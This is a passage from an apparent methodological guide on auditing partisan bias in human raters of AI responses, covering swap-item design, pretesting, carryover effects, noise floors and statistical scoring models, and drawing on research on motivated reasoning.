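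Reversing a finding can change the strength of the evidence even when the rest of the wording stays the same. Another experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* described a study of gun laws in all fifty states. Changing one word reversed the finding, so that states with stricter laws had either lower or higher levels of gun deaths and injuries. But both versions measured strictness with a scorecard from the Brady Campaign, which the text identified as a pro-gun-control group. A reader could reasonably put more trust in a result that went against the group's position than in one that supported it. The graphs also differed, as one panel's axis ran to 60 in the version favourable to gun control and to 125 in the other. To turn this into a swap item, an auditor would need a scorecard from a neutral body and graphs that are mirror images of each other.

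### How much depends on the topic

The meta-analysis by Ditto et al. includes four samples from a 2009 study by MacCoun and Paletz. Each sample evaluated research findings on a different policy. The table gives the partisan gap as a correlation, r, between how congenial a version was and how favourably people evaluated it. Zero means no gap, and a negative value means people favoured the uncongenial version.

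| Topic | Everyone | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | .012 | .270 | −.248 |
| Education policy | .237 | .175 | .317 |
| Capital punishment | .290 | .409 | .186 |
| Medical marijuana | .562 | .518 | .596 |

If equal numbers of people read each version, correlations of .562 and .237 correspond to gaps of about 1.4 and 0.5 standard deviations between the congenial and uncongenial ratings. An auditor would have reported severe bias using only the marijuana finding and no bias using only the gun-control finding.

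On gun control, liberals and conservatives both favoured the liberal-friendly finding, by almost the same amount. Liberals were favouring their own side and conservatives the opposing side, so the two gaps cancelled out in the overall average of .012. Perhaps the liberal-friendly version was better written, or most people found its result easier to believe. In either case, the two versions were not equally convincing to a neutral reader, and the small average doesn't establish that the participants were fair.

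Each sample had different people reading about different findings, so the topic may not explain all of the variation. Across the whole meta-analysis, Ditto et al. found no statistically significant difference between topics, and the effects in the six samples on capital punishment alone ranged from .076 to .643. The largest effect came from Lord and colleagues, who selected students for their strong views. An audit should therefore include several topics, with more than one item on each, and report the results by topic as well as overall.

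Whether an item swaps valence or source seems to matter less for the size of the effect. The average correlation was .236 in the 24 samples that varied the content and .251 in the 27 that varied the source. The samples were of Americans' reactions to political material, not paid ratings of AI responses.

### Rewriting the argument

Most political text that raters see is ordinary argument, without a table or a described study. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann used such arguments. Their paper appeared in *Cognition* under a title that begins "For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role".

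In the first experiment, participants said how much they believed each of eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones relied on flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity. Participants could tell good arguments from bad, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. Asking for beliefs first might have suggested that those beliefs were relevant, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first, and the results were the same.

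In a separate conference paper by the same group, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from 152 Americans, who scored 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Some arguments gave good evidence, some relied on a public figure's endorsement, and some were inconsistent, with a point against the conclusion placed between points in its favour.

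For each step on the seven-point belief scale, ratings changed by about 0.325 points in the direction of the participant's belief, or 1.95 points over the six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true". The largest difference due to quality, between good arguments and appeals to authority, was 1.45 points. The 1.95-point gap is between people at opposite extremes, so the gap between two moderate raters would be much smaller. But people favoured arguments they agreed with by a similar amount whether the arguments were good or bad, so better arguments would not have removed this bias.

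Most of these arguments would not qualify as swap items. The good arguments on each side drew on the best points already made in public debate, so their evidence differed, and one side may have had the better case. For this reason, Ditto et al. excluded experiments that used loosely matched persuasive essays.

The inconsistent arguments in the third Cognition experiment come much closer. According to Hedrih, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

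An auditor could copy this method by writing a few sentences with points on both sides, then rearranging them and changing the conclusion. The order still matters, since readers may give extra weight to whatever comes first or last. But the evidence is the same in both versions and doesn't support either conclusion well, so a careful rater should score both low.

### Writing the minimum-wage item

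One full version of the minimum-wage item might read:

"Some economists expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, and others expect it to bring restaurants more customers. Last year, one state raised its minimum wage by $2 an hour. The state had 200,000 restaurant jobs in the year before the increase, a number that had barely changed for three years. In the year after, it had 206,000, or 3% more. The economist who counted the jobs concludes that the higher wage probably increased restaurant employment."

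The other version reads:

"Some economists expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, and others expect it to bring restaurants more customers. Last year, one state raised its minimum wage by $2 an hour. The number of restaurant jobs there had barely changed for three years, but it fell 3% in the year after the increase, from 200,000 to 194,000. The economist who counted the jobs concludes that the higher wage probably reduced restaurant employment."

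The rater answers the question "How strong is this evidence that the wage increase caused the change in jobs?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Only three things differ between the versions: 206,000 becomes 194,000, "rise" becomes "fall", and "increased" becomes "reduced". The versions are therefore the same length, and they are equally hedged because the economist says "probably" in both. If she had said that the wage "may have helped" employment in one and "destroyed jobs" in the other, a rater could fairly have penalised the second for overconfidence. The change in employment is also the same size in both, at 6,000 jobs.

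The phrase about the previous three years corrects a less obvious mismatch. It establishes that the trend was flat, which makes a 3% rise and a 3% fall equally surprising. Restaurant employment often grows with the population. If it had been growing by 1% a year, a 3% rise would be two points above the trend and a 3% fall four points below it. The fall would then be better evidence that something unusual had happened, and a rater who scored it higher would be right.

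Both versions also have the same flaw, a missing comparison state, and the item doesn't mention it. Lord and colleagues printed criticisms of each study, so their students only had to decide how seriously to take them. Leaving the flaw unstated also tests whether the rater looks for it, which is closer to her ordinary work because AI responses don't come with a list of their errors.

The minimum wage is a good topic because both directions are believable. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* includes an experiment in which Americans watched videos for or against a higher minimum wage. The supporting videos raised the hourly minimum that participants preferred by an estimated $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. The opposing videos lowered it by $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Supporters of each party could evidently take either case seriously,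 at least in that experiment.

For pairwise ratings, the user can describe the study in the prompt and ask whether it is good evidence. In one candidate response, the assistant calls the evidence weak because other things may have changed that year and there is no other state for comparison. In the other, it calls the evidence strong because the economist counted jobs in the same state before and after the increase. Neither response mentions the direction of the result, so the wording of both can stay the same when the finding is reversed. A rater who prefers the critical response only when they dislike the finding is applying a double standard. The format also reveals raters who prefer the uncritical response both times, and are therefore consistent but wrong.

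### Pretesting with readers from both sides

The person who writes an item has political views too, and may not notice that one version sounds more natural than the other. Before using the item, an auditor should test it on equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage, none of whom will be raters. These testers should not know what the item is for.

One group can read a version of the study that hides the direction of the result. It reports that "the number of jobs changed by 3%" and concludes that the wage probably affected employment. If supporters and opponents rate this version differently, they disagree about the method, or one side has guessed the result. Other readers can each see one of the finished versions and report anything that seems odd, unclear or hard to believe. A last group can see both versions side by side and list every difference apart from the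 direction. Because these readers know about the swap, their ratings would be a poor measure of bias, but they can readily find mistakes in the matching.

Recruiting from only one political side would weaken all of these checks. Deans-Browne and Singmann pretested the materials for their first two experiments on 49 people, mostly Democrats, to confirm that the good arguments seemed better than the bad ones. That was a reasonable check on quality but would have been a poor one on political balance, because a phrase that sounds neutral to most Democrats may sound loaded to Republicans.

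The pretest ratings can also help to reveal a mismatch like the one in the gun-control sample. Let D_S be the average rating that supporters give the version with rising employment, minus the average they give the version with falling employment. Let D_O be the same difference for opponents. Then

common gap = (D_S + D_O) / 2, and partisan gap = (D_S − D_O) / 2.

Suppose supporters give the rise 5 and the fall 3, while opponents give both versions 4. D_S is 2 and D_O is 0, so the common gap and the partisan gap are both 1. The version with rising employment may be stronger by a point, with each side adding a point for its own cause. But the two versions could also be equally strong, with supporters biased by two points and opponents unbiased. Both explanations fit the ratings, so a common gap is a reason to re-examine the wording but doesn't prove that the wording is at fault.

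Small pretests will miss small mismatches. If 50 supporters and 50 opponents read each version, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the common gap is about 0.21 points. A mismatch of less than about 0.4 points could easily go unnoticed. It would then increase the measured asymmetry of every rater on one side and reduce it for every rater on the other. Using several items on each topic, some of which happen to favour each side, reduces this error.

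### When there is no fair mirror

Some arguments have no opposite of equal quality, often because the evidence supports one conclusion much better than the other. For example, Deans-Browne and colleagues included the claim that human activity is primarily responsible for climate change. An argument against that claim can be as long and fluent as an argument for it, but it can't have equally good evidence. A rater who scores it lower may simply know the science, so the difference between her scores would reflect her knowledge as well as any bias.

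In that case, the auditor can look for an unsettled question within the same topic, such as whether a carbon tax reduced employment in one town. The auditor can also swap the headings of a table, as long as the question is only about the numbers in the table. If neither is practical, the auditor should drop the mirrored version and score the rater against the answer that the developer's guidelines treat as correct. The item then checks accuracy, so it can reveal mistakes but not a double standard. Even when the evidence is unsettled, a rater may have honest grounds for finding one result more credible than the other, which is one reason people dispute whether an asymmetry reveals a motive.

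Arguments also lack a fair mirror when the policies they recommend have different consequences. Suppose one response recommends approving a new drug and another recommends delaying it, each on the basis of a single small trial. If approving a harmful drug would be much worse than delaying a useful one, a sensible rater will require stronger evidence for approval. Let c be the cost of accepting a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and b the cost of rejecting one that turns out to be right. Accepting it makes sense when the probability p that it is right satisfies

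p > c / (c + b).

If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a 0.5 probability that it is right. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. A rater following the same rule in both cases would therefore accept a recommendation that the evidence makes 80% likely to be right in the first case but not in the second.

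The best remedy is to ask raters about the evidence instead of the recommendation. Losing a job and missing a pay rise are different harms, but the minimum-wage item only asks raters to judge whether a job count establishes a cause. Ditto et al. similarly note that in experiments, innocent explanations for a gap in ratings are less plausible when people rate the quality of the information instead of its conclusion. If raters must judge the recommendation itself, the auditor should choose policies for which a mistake in either direction would do comparable harm.

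Even when the evidence and the stakes are balanced, one version can read as strange. A study finding that the death penalty increases murder could seem bizarre to someone who has only heard debates about whether it deters. Readers may examine a surprising text more closely or suspect a trick, and either reaction can lower its score for reasons unrelated to party. The death-penalty materials in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which follow the 1979 originals, therefore begin by explaining why some people expect executions to encourage violence by example. Kahan and colleagues similarly told participants that new treatments sometimes make rashes worse. The opening sentence of the minimum-wage item serves the same purpose, and it appears in both versions so that either result is believable and neither is favoured.

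If readers in the pretest still find one version odd, the auditor could replace the opposite result with a finding of no effect, which is often more believable. But a change of 3% and a change of zero are not equally strong results, so the new pair needs its own pretest. A source swap may be simpler because it uses the same text in both versions and requires only two believable speakers.

Each of these remedies narrows what the audit covers. An auditor who drops every topic that can't be fairly reversed will learn how raters treat minimum wages and carbon taxes, but not denials of climate change. The audit report should list the omitted topics, since partisan raters may do the most damage where the evidence is one-sided and they dislike the conclusion it supports.

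## Placing swap items in a rating task and scoring the answers

The auditor can have each rater score both versions of an item at different times (a within-subject design) or show each rater one version chosen at random (a between-subject design).

### Both versions or one

Suppose a Democratic rater scores the share-trading paragraph under both labels. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever stays the same about her, such as her strictness and her opinion of share trading, and leaves her own asymmetry between the labels. If she sees only the Democratic label, the auditor can't know how she would have scored the paragraph under the Republican one. The auditor can still compare Democrats who saw different labels, but that comparison measures the asymmetry among Democrats in general and can't identify a biased individual.

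Asking people twice also gives more precise results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the formats in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, give the example of an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A survey needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it if each person answers once, but only 200 to 600 if each answers twice.

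Their own results are slightly less favourable to asking twice. The researchers randomly varied the format of six experiments given to 13,163 Americans, and effects were consistently a little smaller when people answered twice. One experiment measured much the same thing as a swap-item audit. Some people read that Democrats tended to support importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tended to oppose it, and the researchers measured how far this widened the gap in opinion between the two parties' supporters.

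Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, cite an average shrinkage of roughly 20% from this research. At that rate, an asymmetry of 1 point would be measured as 0.8 points, which most auditors could tolerate. But survey respondents lose nothing by answering inconsistently, whereas a paid rater who recognises a pair may adjust her second score to match her first.

To find out whether party labels have distorted a dataset, an auditor should show each rater only one version of an item, so that no rater can recognise the pair. Group estimates of this kind can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge advertising in chatbot responses, ran the same pairwise comparisons with and without a label and repeatedly split the ratings into random halves. The halves gave almost the same results (reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, where 1 is perfect). To find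 out which raters apply a double standard, the auditor has to show them both versions and manage the risks, such as raters recognising the pair.

### Which version comes first

A rater's first score can influence her second, which researchers call carryover. To limit its effect on the results, half the raters should see the congenial version of an item first, and each rater should see the congenial version first in half of her pairs. This balancing removes any influence that is the same in both orders. For example, if everyone scores a paragraph half a point lower on a second reading because it no longer seems fresh, the half point cancels out.

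Balancing does not remove a pull towards consistency. Suppose the true asymmetry is 0.8, and each second score moves 0.2 points towards the first. Raters who began with the congenial version score the uncongenial one 0.2 too high, and raters who began with the uncongenial version score the congenial one 0.2 too low. Both orders give an asymmetry of 0.6, so their average is 0.6 too. In Liu and Zhang's formula,

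expected estimate = τ + δ/2,

where τ is the true effect and δ is the average carryover onto the congenial version minus the average carryover onto the uncongenial one. Here δ is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, which lowers the estimate by 0.2.

The first scores don't have this problem because raters gave them before seeing the other version. The auditor can analyze them alone as a one-version experiment, and so can report the group result for first scores only and for all scores without collecting more ratings.

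It is tempting to test for carryover and ignore it if the test finds nothing, but the test is weak. In a survey experiment on welfare spending that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, the data had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but δ had to reach 0.34 points for the same chance. They recommend calculating how large δ would have to be to overturn the result. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, the answer is

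2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × the estimate.

With a t of 4, δ would have to be slightly larger than the estimate. In the eight papers that Liu and Zhang could check, the absolute value of δ averaged about 0.35 times the estimate. In five of those papers, δ made the effect look smaller, so carryover in an audit may hide a double standard more often than it creates the appearance of one.

### Spacing and disguise

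Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between their repeated questions and concluded that repeating a question was suitable even in very short surveys. However, a source-swap item repeats a whole paragraph, which is easier to remember than a survey question, so a gap of several days is safer.

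Swap items should also match the rest of the task in layout, typical length and instructions. If the only senators in a rater's queue are the ones in swap items, she may work out what those items are for. The auditor can add decoys, such as other political paragraphs from senators of both parties, each shown only once.

Rewording the paragraph between versions would make the repetition harder to notice, but the wording can change the rating. The auditor can keep this from biasing the group result by writing two wordings and randomly choosing which one gets the Democratic label for each rater. The effect of wording then averages out across the panel but not within one rater's pair, so rewording is a poor choice for scoring individuals.

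These additions need not take much of a rater's time. If a rater has 2,000 ordinary tasks, adding 12 swap pairs and 15 repeats of ordinary items means 39 more ratings, or about 2%.

### Unswapped repeats and the noise floor

The repeats measure the noise floor. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

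Their figures from existing datasets give a rough idea of what to expect. They searched PRISM for near-duplicate prompts and responses that the same rater had scored more than once, and report 683 such pairs. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100, which is about one step on a seven-point scale.

This percentage is not a clean measure of rater inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the text had changed at least slightly. The estimate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix to the paper includes a much broader set and reports differences of at least 15 points in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. That set may include different responses to the same prompt, which a consistent rater could rightly score differently.

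The PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of similar prompts. Its 16.7% figure for differences of more than 30 points comes from the three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent, and the results varied widely by subject.

| Subject of the prompts | Average harm rating for each wording | Differences of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
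| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Some pairs may not be equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. They count as equivalent because neither is harmful, but the pair is a poor test of whether raters score the same content consistently. In the reactor pair, raters on average scored one wording about 15 points higher than the other. They may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing automatic shutdowns. If so, some of the apparent noise is a judgment that many raters shared.

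Estimates of how noisy raters are also differ among studies that deliberately repeated items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better".

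In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference. The same raters often disagreed with each other, especially about similarity of meaning, so low agreement within a panel doesn't mean that each rater is inconsistent.

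An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor by repeating items with the same raters, on the same scale and with similar political content. The repeats should also match the swap pairs in how far apart the two versions appear and in whether the two candidate responses switch positions. Otherwise, the repeats and the swap pairs will contain different amounts of noise.

The percentages above ignore the direction of each difference, but a measure of asymmetry must include it. Suppose a fair rater's scores for the two versions differ only through noise, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Her average difference is close to zero if the auditor keeps the signs, but about 1.3 points if the auditor drops them, which makes her look badly biased.

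### Measuring the rater's side

To tell which version is congenial to a rater, the auditor needs to know which side the rater is on. The auditor can't infer this from the swap items, because whichever version the rater scored higher would then count as congenial, and every gap would look like favouritism.

The relevant fact about a rater is which party she supports for a source swap, but usually her position on the issue for a valence swap. A Democrat who opposes a higher minimum wage would probably prefer the version in which employment falls, so recording her as a supporter of the increase because of her party would reverse the sign of her asymmetry.

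Asking raters about their politics just before the swap items may make them think of themselves as partisans. Asking just afterwards reveals the purpose of the items, which may also have influenced the answers. A questionnaire some weeks earlier, with the political questions placed among others about age and education, avoids these problems. Raters may not want an employer to know their politics, so an outside researcher could hold the answers and match them to the ratings by ID code.

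Errors in this measure make a panel look fairer than it is. If both sides have the same true asymmetry and the auditor puts a fraction m of each on the wrong side,

measured asymmetry = (1 − 2m) × true asymmetry.

If 15% of raters are assigned to the wrong side, a true average of 0.3 would appear as 0.21. Raters with no preference between the parties should not be assigned to a side, because neither version is congenial to them. Their scores can still be used to check whether one version is more convincing than the other.

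### Scores or choices

Preference data usually consists of choices, but a numerical score contains more information. Suppose a user's prompt contains the share-trading paragraph, and the rater chooses between a response that calls the argument sound and one that criticises it. The auditor records 1 if the rater picks the favourable response and 0 if the rater picks the critical one. The rater's asymmetry on one pair can then only be 1, 0 or −1.

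If a congenial label raises a rater's chance of picking the favourable response from 40% to 60%, the gap between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores shifts by about 0.81, which could noticeably affect a reward model. But an auditor would need about 94 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift in one rater, assuming her choices are independent.

Asking whether a response is much better or only slightly better recovers some of the lost information. The auditor could also choose candidate responses that are close in quality, since a label can most easily change a close decision. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated close decisions least reliably, so using them adds noise as well as sensitivity.

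Scores also have weaknesses. A rater who gives a good paragraph 7 out of 7 under the uncongenial label can't score it higher under the congenial one. A rater who uses only 4 and 5 will have a smaller asymmetry than one who uses the whole scale, even if their choices are equally biased. And a bias in scores may never affect a choice. If party loyalty raises one response from 5 to 6 and the alternative scores 3, the rater prefers the same response either way.

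For these reasons, numerical scores are better for assessing individual raters, but an estimate of a dataset's bias should use the rating format that produced the dataset.

### The asymmetry of one rater

If d is the rater's asymmetry on one pair, her asymmetry over n pairs and its standard error are

A = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n and SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of her differences.

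Suppose a rater scores both versions of 12 pairs on a seven-point scale. Her mean asymmetry is 0.8, and her differences have a standard deviation of 1.6, so the standard error is 1.6/√12, or 0.46. With only 12 pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about −0.2 to 1.8. These results are compatible with either a serious double standard or none.

If the differences between her unswapped repeats also have a standard deviation of 1.6, ordinary noise could explain all of the variation between pairs. If their standard deviation is much smaller, she probably reacts more strongly to the swap on some topics than on others, which the average of 0.8 doesn't show.

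The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true asymmetry of size Δ, using the usual 5% significance test, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ².

For Δ = 0.8 and s = 1.6, this is 7.84 × 4, or about 32 pairs, though an exact calculation gives 34. With 12 pairs, the chance of detecting a true asymmetry of 0.8 is about 35%. Halving Δ quadruples the number of pairs, so detecting an asymmetry of 0.4 would take about 125 pairs, which would be hard to disguise.

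The auditor could instead give the rater 24 different items, half with a congenial label and half with an uncongenial one. She would never see a text twice, and the auditor could subtract each item's average score to adjust for its quality. But her own opinion of each topic would no longer cancel out. If those opinions vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error rises from 0.46 to about 0.62, and she would need to rate about 43 single items to match the precision of 12 pairs. So this design can give a rough score for someone who rates many items, but it can't show whether the label changed her score for any particular text.

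### A gap that reverses with allegiance

A gap between versions may not be partisan, even when it is measured precisely. The table gives two invented sets of average scores that an auditor might get by showing the share-trading paragraph to supporters of both parties.

| Case | Raters | Democratic label | Republican label | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Democrats | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
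| Same direction | Republicans | 4.6 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Reversed | Democrats | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Reversed | Republicans | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

In one case, Democrats and Republicans both prefer the Democratic senator's version, perhaps because the argument sounds more sincere from a Democrat. In the other, each side prefers its own senator's version. The Democrats' scores are identical in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at Democrats could not tell them apart.

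To separate them, let D_D be the Democratic raters' average score under the Democratic label minus their average under the Republican label, and let D_R be the same difference for Republican raters. The label-by-allegiance interaction is

I = D_D − D_R.

Half of the interaction, (D_D − D_R)/2, is the partisan gap used in pretesting, and (D_D + D_R)/2 is the common gap. If D_D and D_R are both 0.8, the interaction and the partisan gap are zero and the common gap is 0.8. If D_D is 0.8 and D_R is −0.8, the interaction is 1.6, the partisan gap is 0.8 and the common gap is zero.

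When most raters belong to one party, a scoring gap shared by raters of both parties looks partisan. If 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans all score the Democratic version 0.8 points higher, the panel's average asymmetry is 0.64, even though both groups respond to the label in the same way.

The imbalance also reduces precision. Suppose 100 raters each score 12 pairs, and their individual asymmetries have a standard deviation of 0.68. With 50 raters on each side, the standard error of the partisan gap is about 0.07 points, and the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.19. With 90 on one side and 10 on the other, the standard error is about 0.11, and the gap would have to be 0.32 for the same chance of detection. Even then, the panel result is far more precise than any one rater's score.

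An auditor can also subtract the common gap from individual scores. If everyone finds the Democratic version 0.8 points better, a Democrat's asymmetry of 0.8 and a Republican's of −0.8 both become zero. But as in pretesting, a common gap can also arise because only one side is biased. If Democrats favour their own senator by 0.8 and Republicans treat both equally, subtracting the common gap of 0.4 halves the Democrats' asymmetry and gives the fair Republicans an asymmetry of 0.4. The auditor can check for this using raters who support neither party, because a gap due to the text should appear in their scores too.

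### One model for all the ratings

Simple averages treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, and they become awkward when raters have seen different items. An ordered logit model avoids both problems. For rater i and item j, it sets the probability of a score above k at

P(score above k) = σ(uᵢ + vⱼ + λⱼL + (γ + bᵢ)C − cₖ).

uᵢ is how generous rater i is, vⱼ is how good item j is, and the cut-points cₖ divide the hidden scale into the seven possible scores. L is ½ for the Democratic label and −½ for the Republican one, so λⱼ is the common gap between the labels for item j. C is ½ for a congenial version and −½ for an uncongenial one, so γ is the panel's average asymmetry and γ + bᵢ is the asymmetry of rater i. All of these are in log odds. For pairwise choices, the same formula works with a single cut-point.

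In a panel of Democrats, L and C are always equal, so the model can't separate λ from γ. For raters who see both versions, Liu and Zhang recommend adding a term for second readings and another that lets the gap differ between first and second readings. Without these terms, the estimate can be wrong when more raters see one order than the other.

The ordered logit used in the Austrian experiment had no term for the coder's own politics, but its standard errors are a useful guide to how precisely a panel of ten can measure a label's effect. In the replication in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, the standard error for each label is 0.21, so the estimate of 0.00 for the Social Democratic label has a 95% interval of about −0.41 to 0.41. The upper end corresponds to a 50% increase in the odds of a more positive code, so the experiment didn't establish that the centre parties' labels had no effect.

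Label effects also differ between items, so the auditor should let the asymmetry vary by item as well as by rater. Otherwise, if a hundred raters all score the same 12 pairs, the estimate will be precise only for those pairs.

### Partial pooling

An auditor who scores each rater separately will find some who look biased only by chance. Among 200 fair raters, about five would have a statistically significant asymmetry in favour of their own side. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each rater's estimate towards the panel mean, with noisier estimates moving further.

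If μ is the panel's mean asymmetry and τ is now the standard deviation of true asymmetries between raters, the pooled estimate is

μ + w(A − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

The rater in the worked example has an asymmetry of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.46. Suppose the panel mean is 0.3 and the between-rater standard deviation is 0.5. Then w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.21), or about 0.54, and her pooled estimate is 0.3 + 0.54 × 0.5, or about 0.57. If the auditor treats the panel figures as known, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.2, which is narrower than her own interval but still includes zero.

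The auditor has to estimate τ from the panel. The standard deviation of raters' observed asymmetries overestimates τ because it includes noise. If every rater has a standard error of 0.46 and the observed asymmetries have a standard deviation of 0.68, the estimate of τ is about 0.5, since 0.68² is approximately 0.5² + 0.46².

Pooling also assumes that the rater resembles the rest of the panel. If one party's supporters are much more biased than the other's, a single mean would make the more biased group look too fair and the other too partisan. With enough raters from each party, the auditor can estimate a separate mean for each.

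The choice of mean matters less as the rater scores more pairs. If she had scored 32 pairs with the same average and spread, w would rise to 0.76 and her pooled estimate to 0.68.

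## Whether an asymmetry shows motivated judgment

An audit may find that raters on each side favour their own side by more than noise can explain. Such a result would show that the swap changed their ratings, but not why. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such asymmetries arise because people want one side to look better.

### The evidence for partisan bias

The broadest evidence is the meta-analysis by Ditto et al., which pools 51 samples from 38 articles, with 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives evaluated closely matched material, for example by rating a study's methods or saying whether they approved of a politician's behaviour. Ditto et al. left out experiments that measured only a general attitude afterwards, such as support for capital punishment. Two people who start far apart and learn the same amount from a study will still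 disagree afterwards, so their disagreement isn't evidence of bias.

The average partisan gap was equivalent to a correlation of .245, or about half a standard deviation if equal numbers of people saw each version. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about three-quarters of a point. The gap was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 samples. Its average size was similar for source and content swaps, and it did not differ significantly between students, online volunteers and nationally representative samples.

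This average is a poor forecast for any particular audit. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in 95% of comparable studies, runs from .003 to .486, or from almost no gap to about 1.1 standard deviations. None of the five features that Ditto et al. examined explained the variation. The gap averaged .266 in published experiments and .139 in unpublished ones. Researchers or journals may therefore have left some weak results unpublished, although the comparison included only nine unpublished samples and a separate test based on sample size found no sign of publication bias.

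Inferring bias from these gaps relies on the invariance principle. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019), a reply to critics, points out that psychologists make the same inference elsewhere. When people rate an essay lower when told a woman wrote it, researchers treat the difference as evidence of sex bias.

Ditto et al. also asked 401 online workers whether results of this kind demonstrate bias. Each worker read about one of four results, and more than 90% said yes in every case. The figure was 98% for the result that people rate a study's methods higher when they like its conclusion. This agreement would help a developer get raters to accept the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is correct, because people's intuitions about evidence are often mistaken.

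### The dispute over left and right

The average gap was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, reject the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They argue that researchers chose topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid left-right differences. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate bias in general may look for an issue that provokes both sides equally, and pooling many such experiments would make the sides look alike.

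Ditto et al. agree that few of the experiments were designed to compare liberals and conservatives. Most of the original articles didn't report separate results for the two groups, so the team had to request the data. They consider this an advantage, because experimenters with no interest in the comparison had little reason to distort it. They add that researchers in a mostly liberal profession might just as easily have chosen topics that hide liberal bias.

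They also argue that equal loyalty need not produce equal bias. Democrats and Republicans could be equally attached to their parties, yet Democrats might judge a bill by its contents while Republicans judge it by its sponsor. The experiments could have revealed that difference.

A representative sample of topics would help settle the dispute, but Ditto et al. doubt that anyone could define one. The results of individual experiments depend on their material. In the Ditto et al. figures, Bullock's health-care experiment has a correlation of .106 for liberals and .449 for conservatives, while a 2013 experiment by Crawford and colleagues on several social policies has .536 for liberals and −.201 for conservatives. An auditor with a dozen items could, even unintentionally, choose topics that make either party's supporters look worse.

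Baron and Jost also object that it makes no sense to discuss bias without standards of accuracy. Ditto et al. reply that accuracy describes a belief, whereas bias describes how a person reached it. In their hypothetical example, liberals scrutinise arguments against the reality of climate change but accept weak and strong arguments for it equally readily. These liberals would be biased in favour of a true belief. Likewise, a rater's asymmetry is not evidence that her side is wrong about an issue, and being right about the issue is not evidence that she judged both versions evenly.

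### Why excludability can fail

Another of Baron and Jost's objections is more serious for swap items. They argue that the bias in these experiments is not irrational, because people may reasonably use their existing beliefs to evaluate something new.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes a related argument about cause and effect and examines two common designs. In outcome switching, the same methods lead to a congenial or an uncongenial conclusion, as in the minimum-wage item. In party cues, the same information comes with a congenial or an uncongenial endorsement, much as in the share-trading item.

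Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate excludability, the assumption that the swap affects ratings only through the motive under study. Assigning versions at random lets a researcher conclude that the swap caused the gap. But a single swap can change several things in a reader's mind at once. In the simplest case, where the influences add up and noise has averaged out,

asymmetry = effect of motive + effect of prior belief + effect of changed meaning.

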